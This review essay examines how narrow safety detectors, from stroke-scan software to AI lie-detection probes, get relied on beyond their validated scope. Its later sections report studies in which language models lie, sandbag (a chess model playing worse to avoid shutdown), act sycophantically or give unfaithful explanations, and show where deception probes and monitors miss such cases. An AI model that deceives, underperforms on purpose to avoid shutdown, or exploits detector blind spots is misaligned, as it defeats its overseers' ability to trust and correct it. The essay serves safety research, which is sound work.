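# How narrow safety tools get used beyond their validated scope

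## What it means for a safety tool to have a scope

Some hospitals use software that checks brain scans for a blockage in a large artery, a common cause of stroke, and alerts a specialist when it detects a possible blockage. A clinician who sees no alert may conclude that the patient has had no stroke, but the software checks only certain arteries and misses some blockages in those.

A detector is software that flags cases of a particular failure. Detectors are common wherever there is more to check than people can check by hand. Radiologists use them on scans, pilots on instrument readings, and AI developers on the output of language models, where a detector may look for lies or dangerous instructions. A detector's scope is roughly the range of situations in which there is evidence that it works. People sometimes rely on a detector outside that range. They may take the absence of a flag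 as a sign that nothing is wrong, even with things the detector cannot detect. Researchers have studied how often this happens, what harm it does and whether clearly stating a tool's limits prevents it, but mostly in medicine and aviation and very little in AI safety.

### How to read a detector's scores

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean cases it does not flag. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* (Mellander, Hillal and colleagues, 2023) reports both for a commercial stroke tool, tested on scans from 400 patients in southern Sweden. Half were consecutive patients scanned for any reason. The other half later had a clot removed, so blockages were far more common than in ordinary practice. In the arteries that supply the front and sides of the brain, for which the maker trained the software, it found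 about 110 of 203 blockages, a sensitivity of 54 percent, and its specificity was 93 percent. Earlier studies of the same software had reported sensitivities from 73 to 98 percent, and Mellander and colleagues could not fully explain the gap.

To interpret an unflagged scan, a clinician needs the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that really are clean, rather than the sensitivity or specificity. In the Swedish study it was 67 percent, so about a third of the negative results were wrong. This value depends heavily on how common blockages are. If only one scan in ten held a blockage, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a negative predictive value of about 95 percent. An unflagged scan would then look far more reassuring, even though the software would still miss nearly half of all blockages.

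Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The usual measure of their performance is the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't show how many bad cases the detector catches at the threshold in use. It also averages over whatever mix of bad cases the testers collected.

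A high overall score can hide poor performance on one kind of case, as a lie detector for language models shows. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.94 for the probe on a smaller Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. Most of the lies in the test came from models instructed to lie. Only 271 of 2,979 lies from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one were spontaneous, and at the working threshold the probe flagged 9 percent and 2 percent of those. The AUROC can still be high because, when all the lies are compared with the same set of truthful answers, it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of lie, weighted by their number. A probe that separated instructed lies perfectly and guessed at random on spontaneous ones would score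 about 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger.

### Validated scope and its dimensions

A tool's validated scope is the set of failures, inputs, users and conditions for which someone has tested its performance. A detector may also work well outside that scope, but nobody has the evidence to know whether it does.

Scope has several dimensions, and a user can go outside one while staying within all the others. The most obvious dimension is the type of failure. According to its manual, the Swedish hospitals' stroke software covers arteries at the front and sides of the brain. When Mellander and colleagues ran it on 17 blockages in the arteries at the back, it found none of them.

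The input, the population and the user are easier to overlook. *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), guidance from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives an example in which testing doesn't match the intended use on any of the three. A maker offers software that helps general practitioners look for gallbladder cancer on ultrasound in adults aged 18 to 70. The test images all came from one type of ultrasound machine, so a practice with a different machine would supply untested inputs. More than 80 percent of the patients were women, and their ages ran from 43 to 79, so a man of 25 falls outside the tested population. Specialist radiographers had operated the scanner, and the maker had never checked whether general practitioners could use the product.

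For an AI safety detector, the population is the set of models it monitors. *Did You Lie* compares four lie detectors on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. The detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on those trained to lie. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, on cases unlike the training data, their fine-tuned detectors barely beat a model only prompted to look for lies.

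The last dimension is the tool's place in the workflow. Makers offer this class of stroke software to reorder the radiologist's queue, and the US regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, keeps the ordinary reading as the default for every scan. A hospital that let unflagged scans go unread would be using the software out of scope, even if theSoftware, patients and type of blockage were all the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent health care providers a reminder of this, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022).

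### Intended use, off-label use and scope statements

Intended use is the purpose for which a maker offers a product, and regulators judge the product against it. Regulators in the United States and the European Union infer it largely from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising, as Thorogood, Touré and colleagues (2018) explain in *Genetic database software as medical devices*. Because intended use is the maker's claim, it can easily be wider than the validated scope, which rests on evidence. In the gallbladder example, the regulator requires the maker to test the software with general practitioners and narrow the claim to patients aged 45 to 75.

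Off-label use is the use of an approved drug or device for a purpose, patient or condition that its approved label does not cover. *Automated Detection of Off-Label Drug Use* (Jung, LePendu and colleagues, 2014) raises the concern that nobody has evaluated such uses for safety and efficacy. A doctor may still have good reasons for such use and no approved alternative. US clinicians may use products off-label, as BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software* notes, but makers may not freely promote such use. A probe for deception has no approved label, so the nearest equivalent is using it beyond its validated scope.

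A scope statement is any text that tells users what a tool's makers tested it for and what users should not rely on it to do. It may be a drug label, a page in a manual or a line on the screen. Whether such text works is an open question. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records expert opinion from a February 2026 workshop, which made no measurements. Participants thought that lay users may not notice when an AI medical product operates outside its intended purpose, and that disclaimers alone do not protect these users enough.

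### What reliance does to checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two errors that can follow. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist skims an unflagged scan and overlooks a clot. In a commission error, a person acts on an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence in plain view, as when a radiologist calls in the surgical team because of a false alert. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concludes that imperfect aids produce both errors.

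Using a safety tool outside its scope should tend to produce omission errors. A detector usually raises no alert for a failure it cannot recognize, and to the user this looks the same as a clean case.

Substitution is dropping another check because a detector is in place. Omission errors happen to people who are still supposed to look, whereas in substitution somebody, often a manager, has decided that they no longer need to, so even a very careful person can't catch what the detector misses. *Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* reports that a hospital's stroke software, used alone, would have missed 11 blockages that doctors could have treated by removing the clot. Eight of them were in the M2 segment, the smaller branches of the brain's middle artery. In AI safety, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes layering several measures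 so that society does not depend too much on any one of them. Substitution removes those layers, and the detector may cover only part of what the dropped check used to catch.

### Three situations that look alike

The reason a clot was missed matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the next miss, even though it makes no difference to how badly off the patient is.

Sometimes a tool works badly within its scope. The manual for the software that Mellander and colleagues tested says it covers the far end of the internal carotid artery and the M2 segment, but it found none of 20 blockages of one carotid type and only 13 percent of those in the nearer half of M2. A clinician who relied on it there was following the instructions, so making them more prominent would not have helped. The tool needs to be improved or its claimed scope narrowed. The probe that missed spontaneous lies is another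 example, because those lies were part of its own test and the headline figure obscured its failure to detect them.

In other cases the tool is sound enough, but somebody uses it outside its scope. The 17 missed blockages at the back of the brain are an example, because the manual never listed them among the blockages the tool could find. The mistake was relying on the tool to find them, which a scope statement could at least address.

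Some tools have no stated scope. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) checked the intended use statements of 139 AI products on the European market for six basic items, including the disease, the patients and the user. They found 132 of the statements incomplete, and only 29 named a patient population. One described its product only as software for prioritizing radiographs and emphasizing abnormalities. If a statement sets no limit, a user cannot be said to exceed it. When a maker doesn't specify the population, the MHRA, the UK regulator, assumes the largest one possible, and there is little reason to expect a busy clinician to assume a smaller one.

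These situations are not always easy to separate. Mellander and colleagues suspect that the software's training data contained too few examples of the kind of carotid blockage it missed. If the maker's tests had the same gap, the misses fell within the intended use but outside what the maker had properly validated, because the manual used one anatomical term for two kinds of blockage that the software handles very differently. AI safety detectors are more prone to this problem because "deception" is much less precisely defined than a stretch of artery. A developer can honestly describe a tool as a deception detector after testing it on one kind of lie.

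### The evidence available

Hardly anyone has directly observed people using AI safety detectors out of scope, so most of the evidence about this behavior comes from neighboring fields. Some kinds of that evidence apply to AI safety tools better than others. The comparison with drugs already has advocates. *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs*, from MIT News, presents Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie's argument that AI systems in health care should carry responsible-use labels modeled on those of prescription drugs.

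| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short for AI safety tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI safety detectors on unfamiliar failures | How far performance drops outside the validated scope | No users take part, so the tests leave reliance unmeasured |
| Records of off-label drug and device use | How often professionals go beyond a label, and how patients fare | Doctors often go off-label knowingly, while a detector's user may not realize it |
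| Cases of deployed detectors | How reliance on a narrow tool leads to harm in practice | Cases tend to surface after something goes wrong, so they give no rates |
| Laws, labels and product documents | What makers must tell users, and what they do tell them | A document is no proof that anyone read it |
| Experiments on automation bias and on warnings | Whether an aid's silence, or a stated limit, causes people to check less or more | Tasks are often short and artificial, and many participants are not professionals |
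| Studies of label changes | Whether real behavior shifted after a new warning | Other events at the same time can produce the same shift |

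## Theory: why people stretch a narrow tool, and when that does harm

An unflagged case should reassure people more about some failures than others. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

### What an unflagged case is worth

Suppose a detector built to find failure A checks 1,000 cases. Ten contain failure A, 30 contain other kinds of failure, and 960 are clean. The detector flags 90 percent of the A cases, 5 percent of the other failures and 1 percent of the clean cases. Over many such batches, the average counts are as follows.

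| | Cases | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Other failures | 30 | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Clean | 960 | 9.6 | 950.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 20.1 | 979.9 |

Before the check, 1 percent of the cases contained failure A. Only one of the 979.9 unflagged cases does, or about 0.1 percent, so the chance of A has fallen roughly tenfold. The chance of any failure has fallen only from 4 percent to about 3 percent, because 29.5 of the unflagged cases still contain one. A user who assumes that an unflagged case has no failures will be right 97 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for someone who assumes that every case is clean and uses no detector. Because most cases are clean anyway, experience does little to correct the user's assumption.

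The false alarm rate barely affects this result. If the detector flagged 10 percent of clean cases instead of 1 percent, the chance of a failure in an unflagged case would rise from 3.0 to 3.3 percent. The mix of failures matters much more. With 30 cases of A and ten of the others, the chance would be 1.3 percent. The detector's catch rate on failures outside its scope also matters, and users seldom know either that rate or the mix. A catch rate of 5 percent is not especially pessimistic, given that the probe described earlier flagged so few spontaneous lies.

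### Replacing a review with a detector

Now suppose the organization also has a general review, in which people look at every case and catch half of the failures of each kind. The table shows how many failures go undetected under each arrangement. The last row assumes that the review and the detector miss cases independently.

| Checks in place | A missed | Others missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
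| None | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Review alone | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Detector alone | 1 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| Review and detector | 0.5 | 14.25 | 14.75 |

Adding the detector to the review is worthwhile because it cuts misses from 20 to about 15. If the organization then drops the review, misses rise to 29.5, about double the number with both and far more than the 20 with the review alone.

Managers could easily conclude the opposite from the organization's own records. The review alone found 20 failures in each batch, and the detector alone finds 10.5. Managers who count known failures will see the number fall by nearly half and may think things are going well. If they track only failure A, they will see a real improvement, from five misses to one.

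Assuming independence makes little difference, even though it sounds like the shakiest assumption here. The detector catches so few failures other than A that, together with the review, it would leave between 13.5 failures undetected, if their misses overlapped as little as possible, and 16, if they overlapped as much as possible. The assumption that the review is equally good at catching every kind of failure matters more. If the 20 failures it catches included all ten cases of A, adding the detector would still leave 19 undetected, compared with 10.5 if they included none.

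Replacing the review with the detector would be safe, meaning that no more failures would go undetected, under conditions an organization can check. The detector alone catches about 26 percent of all failures, so replacing a review that catches fewer than that would be safe. Replacing a review that catches half would be safe only if failure A made up at least 53 percent of all failures, or if the detector caught at least 37 percent of the other kinds. These comparisons treat all failures as equally bad. If one missed A did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as another missed failure, relying on the detector alone would result in less harm than relying on the review alone.

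An organization that already has both the detector and the review faces a stricter test, because the two together leave 14.75 failures undetected. It can drop the review safely only if the review catches almost nothing that the detector misses, or if the money saved pays for a better check.

### Why trust spreads further than the evidence

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research into trust between people, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust can fail to match a tool in several ways. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the tool's capability. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Functional specificity is how much a person trusts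 each function on its own merits instead of trusting the system as a whole.

Out-of-scope use is mostly a problem of functional specificity. The user of the invented detector should hold two separate beliefs about it, that it catches 90 percent of A and that it catches 5 percent of other failures. Someone who has only seen it tested on A may hold a single belief, that it catches 90 percent of all failures. That person's trust is calibrated for A but far too high for other failures.

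Lee and See also explain why people extend trust in this way. Trust guides how much people rely on automation that is too complex to understand fully. They base that trust on how well the tool performs, how it works and why its designers made it, and they infer one of these from another. A developer who has watched a "deception detector" catch lies told on instruction may infer that it measures deception in general. Trust should also change as a tool's performance changes over time. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

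Experiments on systems with several parts give some support to the idea that people judge such systems as a whole. In Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), 36 people monitored two gauges during a simulated drone flight, each with an automated aid of different reliability. They seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one reliability value for the whole system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that in Keller and Rice's 2010 study, an unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one beside it. The sample was small, and with only two gauges the unreliable aid made up half the system, but later experiments with four and eight gauges gave similar results.

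These experiments mainly show people losing trust, which is less dangerous for a safety tool than gaining too much. Rice and colleagues asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, in some cases one where the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Those who imagined the mistake also trusted the autopilot, flaps and landing gear less, though they knew nothing about how well these worked. People who lose trust like this will probably check too much. If people really do hold a single level of trust for the whole system, a good record in one part should also raise their trust in a weak part, but this is an inference from the averaging.

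People also don't always lump the parts together. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, note that in early studies of a simulated pasteurization plant, trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. In their own experiment, 82 students controlled the lights in four rooms through a simulated smart home, and the automation for one room became unreliable. Trust changed for every room when a single voice assistant ran them all, but when each room had its own assistant, trust fell only for the faulty one. Students in both groups cut back their use of only the faulty room's automation, so their trust ratings were a poor predictor of their behavior.

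The evidence that good performance on one task raises people's expectations on other tasks comes from studies of AI assistants and robots. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30 percent for spotting grammar errors, 60 percent for planning travel and 90 percent for answering questions about pictures. Each person did all three tasks, in varying order. For every ten points higher they rated the assistant at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next.

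Biswas and colleagues treat zero carry-over as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, since a system's success at one task is often some evidence of how it will do at another. Their finding on feedback is more worrying for detector use. Participants saw the right answer after every trial but still revised their beliefs at only about half the rate Bayes' rule prescribes. People who use a detector outside its scope usually get no such feedback, because nobody tells them about the failures it missed.

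How far trust spreads depends on how similar the tasks look. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a household robot or a simulated self-driving car succeed or fail at two tasks, then rated how much they trusted it to do others. Their trust changed most for tasks in the same category, such as picking up a different object, but it also changed somewhat for tasks in a different category, such as crossing a room. After watching the robot succeed, people extended their trust more readily to tasks they thought were easier.

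That is a sensible rule for judging a person, but a machine's strengths may not follow it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who assumes it can do all mathematics may get worse results from it than from a model that can do only arithmetic, if the weaker model's limits are easier to see. They collected almost 19,000 judgments in which people saw how a model answered one question and predicted how it would do on another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer didn't change people's predictions about the second, so people don't generalize indiscriminately. But where mistakes had serious consequences, the larger models of the time could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose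 for them, because short interactions had left people overconfident.

A small study suggests another limit on how far trust spreads. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) used one AI agent for five tasks and trusted it least with drafting email, rating it 3.10, compared with about 3.9 for advisory and low-stakes tasks. They also wanted to approve its emails far more than anything else it did, apparently because they disliked it taking irreversible actions without permission. A detector that raises no flag doesn't appear to be doing anything, so people are unlikely to be as cautious with it.

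None of these people were using an AI safety detector, so the studies don't show how far a developer's trust would spread. They do suggest that trust could spread too far between cases that look alike. An instructed lie and a spontaneous one look almost identical to a human reader, so a developer who trusts a detector on the first will probably be quick to trust it on the second.

### Busy people and new settings

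People can come to rely more on a tool even when they believe nothing false about it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency largely through attention. It occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A busy reviewer may know that a detector covers only failure A and still give unflagged cases a shorter look.

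In the worked example, the detector leaves 29.5 failures among the unflagged cases, and the review is supposed to catch half of them. If the reviewers became less careful and caught fewer than about 32 percent, more than 20 failures would go undetected, and the organization would have been better off with the review alone. This could happen even though the organization never decided to drop a check.

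In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. Excessive trust can cause it, but people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. They add that general-purpose language models can give the false impression of being competent at everything. A scope statement might correct that impression, but a reviewer who is short of time would still have a reason to rely on the tool.

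Organizations stretch tools too, by moving them to new settings. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call one version of this mistake the portability trap. Computer scientists value reusable code, but a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. A detector that worked well for a research team who read every flagged transcript may do little good at a company where nobody checks the flags, even if its sensitivity stays the same.

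### The case for stretching a tool

Some extrapolation is unavoidable because tests use past cases, and users apply the tool to new ones, which always differ a little. A hospital that refused to use software on any patient who differed from the test patients could not use it at all. Many differences turn out not to matter, and a user who understands the tool well may have sound reasons to expect that a particular difference won't.

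People also stretch a narrow tool because they often have nothing better. If the organization in the example had no review, the detector would reduce the undetected failures from 40 to 29.5, but most of that gain comes from failure A. An organization that cared only about the other 30 failures would catch 1.5 of them, with nearly ten false alarms. That might still be worth it if the failures were serious and the alarms easy to check. AI developers can be in this position when a new kind of misbehavior appears and they only have detectors for older kinds.

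Tests of a tool outside its validated scope may never be run, because the people best placed to run them have little reason to pay for them. When a drug's patent has expired, a company that funds a trial of a new use cannot stop its rivals from selling the same drug for that use. The maker of a detector may already be earning money from customers who use it beyond its scope, and a test could show that they should stop. A good result would let the maker advertise the new use, but the new market may be too small to cover the cost of the test. A user who paid for a test would bear its whole cost, while other users would benefit without paying. Research groups that release a probe for free have no sales to recover the cost from. Evidence for a use is therefore often missing because no one had enough reason to fund a test, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the use fails.

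These are good arguments for running a detector on cases it wasn't tested for. They are much weaker arguments for dropping another check, because an additional tool can help even if it misses most failures, but a replacement has to catch most of them to be safe.

### Telling sound extrapolation from error

The most direct evidence is a test on confirmed cases of the new failure, in the setting and at the threshold where people will use the detector. Such a test can be small if it only has to distinguish between very different detection rates. Suppose the detector catches either 5 percent or 50 percent of the new failures. Out of 20 confirmed cases, it would flag about one at the lower rate and about ten at the higher rate. A rule that accepts the tool if it flags at least five would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time at either rate. Distinguishing 40 percent from 50 percent would take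 far more cases.

Finding confirmed cases is the hard part. An organization that has none can thoroughly examine a random sample of unflagged cases. If 3 percent of them contain a failure, as in the example, a sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But the audit has to be better than the ordinary review. A review that catches only half of all failures would have a 78 percent chance of finding one in the same sample, so finding nothing would be less reassuring. If a thorough audit of 300 unflagged cases found nothing, the organization could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below about 1 percent.

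Before replacing an existing review with a detector, an organization should run both on the same cases for a while and compare what each one misses. Separate accuracy figures can't show whether the detector finds the failures the review used to find.

Knowing how a detector works can help people choose which new uses to test, but it can't replace the test, as the probe's misses on spontaneous lies show. A user's sense that two failures are similar is even weaker evidence, because the detector may respond to features the user can't see. Even after a good result, a developer who retrains the model that a probe monitors needs to test the probe again, because it is then being used on a new population.

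## Benchmark tests: how AI safety detectors perform on failures they were not built for

AI researchers can test a detector on new kinds of failure without waiting for them to occur, because they can instruct or train a model to produce them. They have done this mainly with lie detectors, which look for statements a model makes while knowing them to be false, and guard models, which label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harm categories. Both usually do worse on unfamiliar failures, sometimes no better than guessing, but the drop varies widely, and in a few tests there was hardly any.

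### How researchers train and test a lie detector

A language model turns each word or part of a word it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of finding the weights. Researchers give the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best separate the two sets of activations. They cut each statement short, for example at "The blue whale is the...", so that the probe cannot just learn whether the statement is true.

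A fine-tuned lie detector is a language model with extra training on labeled examples. Hopkins and colleagues gave a model transcripts that ended with a question such as "Did you lie?" and trained it to answer A for yes or B for no.

Researchers test a detector on a new kind of lie by leaving that kind out of the training data and then scoring the detector on it without retraining. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, scores probes trained on lies that models were instructed to tell on three other kinds of lie. A low score might only mean that the new lies are hard to detect, so training another detector directly on them is a useful check. When Natarajan and colleagues did this for ten datasets, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them. Detectors trained this way may partly exploit quirks of a dataset, but such high scores suggest that low scores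 without this training come from the change of dataset rather than a lack of information in the activations.

### Early success, and the tests that followed

Probes have sometimes performed well on data unlike their training data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses.

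Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this insufficient as a robust defense. The false alarm rate also came from chats unrelated to deception, so it is little guide to how often the probe would flag honest answers in situations that invite a lie. Later work summarized by Natarajan and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built a broader test, *Liars' Bench*, with lies and honest answers from six scenarios. Hopkins and colleagues summarize its main finding as a failure of detectors to generalize across types of lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the best detector overall was a second language model that read and judged the transcript. But it could not detect one type of lie, in which a model falsely denies knowing something, because the transcript doesn't show whether the model knows it.

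When Natarajan and colleagues applied the standard recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, the results were much weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. On deliberate underperformance, the probe scored 0.518, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had scored above 0.96 with the Llama model. The best score was 0.984, on lies that the instructions explicitly asked for. The worst was 0.374, on a dataset where the model was often playing a role that gave it a reason to lie. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one case, it flagged a truthful answer about software faults in the 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

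They then tried to improve performance by changing the instructions used in training. Some of the new probes targeted particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average AUROC by only 0.032. Picking the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average by 0.108, to 0.797.

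Some of that larger gain must be luck, because picking the best of many probes usually overstates how good it is. But it isn't all luck, because when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one known kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. They conclude that organizations should decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. This is sensible advice for failures that an organization can foresee, but it doesn't help with the others. Even the best targeted probe reached only 0.697 on the dataset that had been hardest for the standard one.

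Some deception doesn't involve lying, and a detector trained on false statements may miss it. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, wrote honest, false and misleading answers to 97 questions. For example, a misleading answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey, which is true but suggests that the hippopotamus is a predator. Probes trained on true and false statements caught 84 percent of the lies in both a Llama and a Gemma model, but only 54 percent of the misleading answers in the Llama model and 47 percent in the Gemma model. They also flagged about a fifth of the honest answers.

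When Berger trained and tested the probes on statements placed in a short dialogue, the probes caught 74 and 64 percent of the misleading answers and raised fewer false alarms. But the models were only processing prepared answers, so the probes might behave differently when a model generates a misleading answer itself.

### Training on half the lies and testing on the rest

Hopkins and colleagues worked in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which train AI safety researchers. They suspected that earlier detectors had failed because they were trained on lies that the models had not come up with themselves. They therefore put models from eight families under pressure in 12 settings and collected the resulting lies along with honest answers, about 200,000 labeled examples in all.

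The settings vary widely. In one, a model acting as a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction that it acknowledges when asked neutrally. In another, a chess-playing model picks a worse move after being told it will be shut down if its rating rises too high. Deliberately underperforming like this, or falsely claiming to be unable to do something, is called sandbagging. In a third, a model chooses a wrong multiple-choice answer that is marked with a star, then gives a plausible explanation that never mentions the star. Other settings test sycophancy, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

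The team then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the new types, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than the same model with only a prompt. Longer training didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples. Training on a wider mix of lies didn't help either.

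Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. A detector trained on models that falsely denied an ability with ASCII text also did well on chess sandbagging, which likewise involves pretending to be unable to do something. But detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognized sandbagging, and those trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did. A user who thinks of all these cases as lies would expect far more transfer than there was.

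They suggest three explanations:

- A model may not know why it gave an answer. If the star influenced its choice but not its explanation, it has made up a reason without hiding anything. Asking it whether it lied cannot then bring out the truth, and training it to say yes cannot give it the missing knowledge.
- Some of the supposed lies may be reflexes. An unsure model may switch its answer because the wording of the question tipped it one way, without any plan to mislead.
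- A role may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role, and the detector may only learn to notice the change of role.

In each case, a detector can score well on familiar types of failure by learning to recognize the setting. Hopkins and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings to see which explanation is right.

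The last two explanations suggest that some labels are wrong, and there are other signs of this. The team first labeled lies by simple rules, such as whether an answer changed under pressure. When GPT-5 checked the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed, and for one form of sycophancy 46 percent did. The team also compared GPT-5's labels with a human annotator's on about ten examples of each kind. The two agreed on every case of sycophancy but on only 70 percent of the unfaithful explanations.

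Random labeling errors can't explain the gap between familiar and new types, because they would have lowered both scores. Systematic errors could explain some of it. If GPT-5 consistently misjudges one kind of behavior, a detector trained on its labels will learn the same mistake and score well on that kind, but the mistake won't help it on other kinds. The 0.95 may therefore be somewhat too high as a measure of lie detection. The low scores on new types still matter to users, since a company that builds its own detector will have similar trouble labeling lies.

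### Is there a general signal for lying?

Poor transfer doesn't show that a model represents every kind of lie separately. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But such probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did equally badly when the user had asked for false statements, which meant that a true statement counted as a lie.

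A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie together worked well on each, about as well as the best specialized probe for that kind. So at least one weighting of the activations separates truth from falsehood across all these cases, and training on one kind of lie at a time fails to find it. This is the best evidence that a general lie detector is possible, but not yet that anyone has built one, because the probe's training data included every kind of lie in the test. Researchers would still need to test whether it catches kinds of lie left out of its training data.

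Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer, accounting for 98 percent of the variation. For probes with weights *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ, the first trained elsewhere and the second on the new kind of lie, it is

*w*ᴬ·Σ*w*ᴮ / √((*w*ᴬ·Σ*w*ᴬ)(*w*ᴮ·Σ*w*ᴮ)),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The top line is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is simply the correlation between the scores they give to the same cases. The close fit is then not very surprising, because a probe that scores cases much as a specialist does will perform much as the specialist does. Nor can the measure warn a user in advance. Calculating it requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie, and anyone with the labeled examples to train one could test the old probe on them directly.

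How well a probe transfers also depends on the model's training. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the large Llama model without chat training, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Other studies find that probes transfer to new settings to some extent, but that this transfer can be overestimated. *Rift* (2026) reports an average score of 0.873 when probes were applied to a different prompt format within one model family. Its probes also transferred between languages, even after honest and deceptive prompts were adjusted to equal length. Transfer between model families held up less well under the same control, so some of it may have come from prompt length. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares seven types of probe and finds that more complex ones help only in some cases, while the choice of lies in the training data makes a substantial difference.

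A detector applied to new data may also keep catching lies but raise too many false alarms, which is a nuisance but one the user will notice. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests detectors on a dataset other than the one used to train them. The detectors worked reasonably well for Llama models, but for Qwen models they flagged more than 30 percent of truthful responses at the threshold that caught 90 percent of lies.

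### Large models that read the transcript

The strongest evidence that lie detectors need not be narrow comes from models with no special training. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when they prompted it to look for lies. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and smaller models scored close to chance. All of the models were better at judging whether another AI had lied than whether they had lied themselves.

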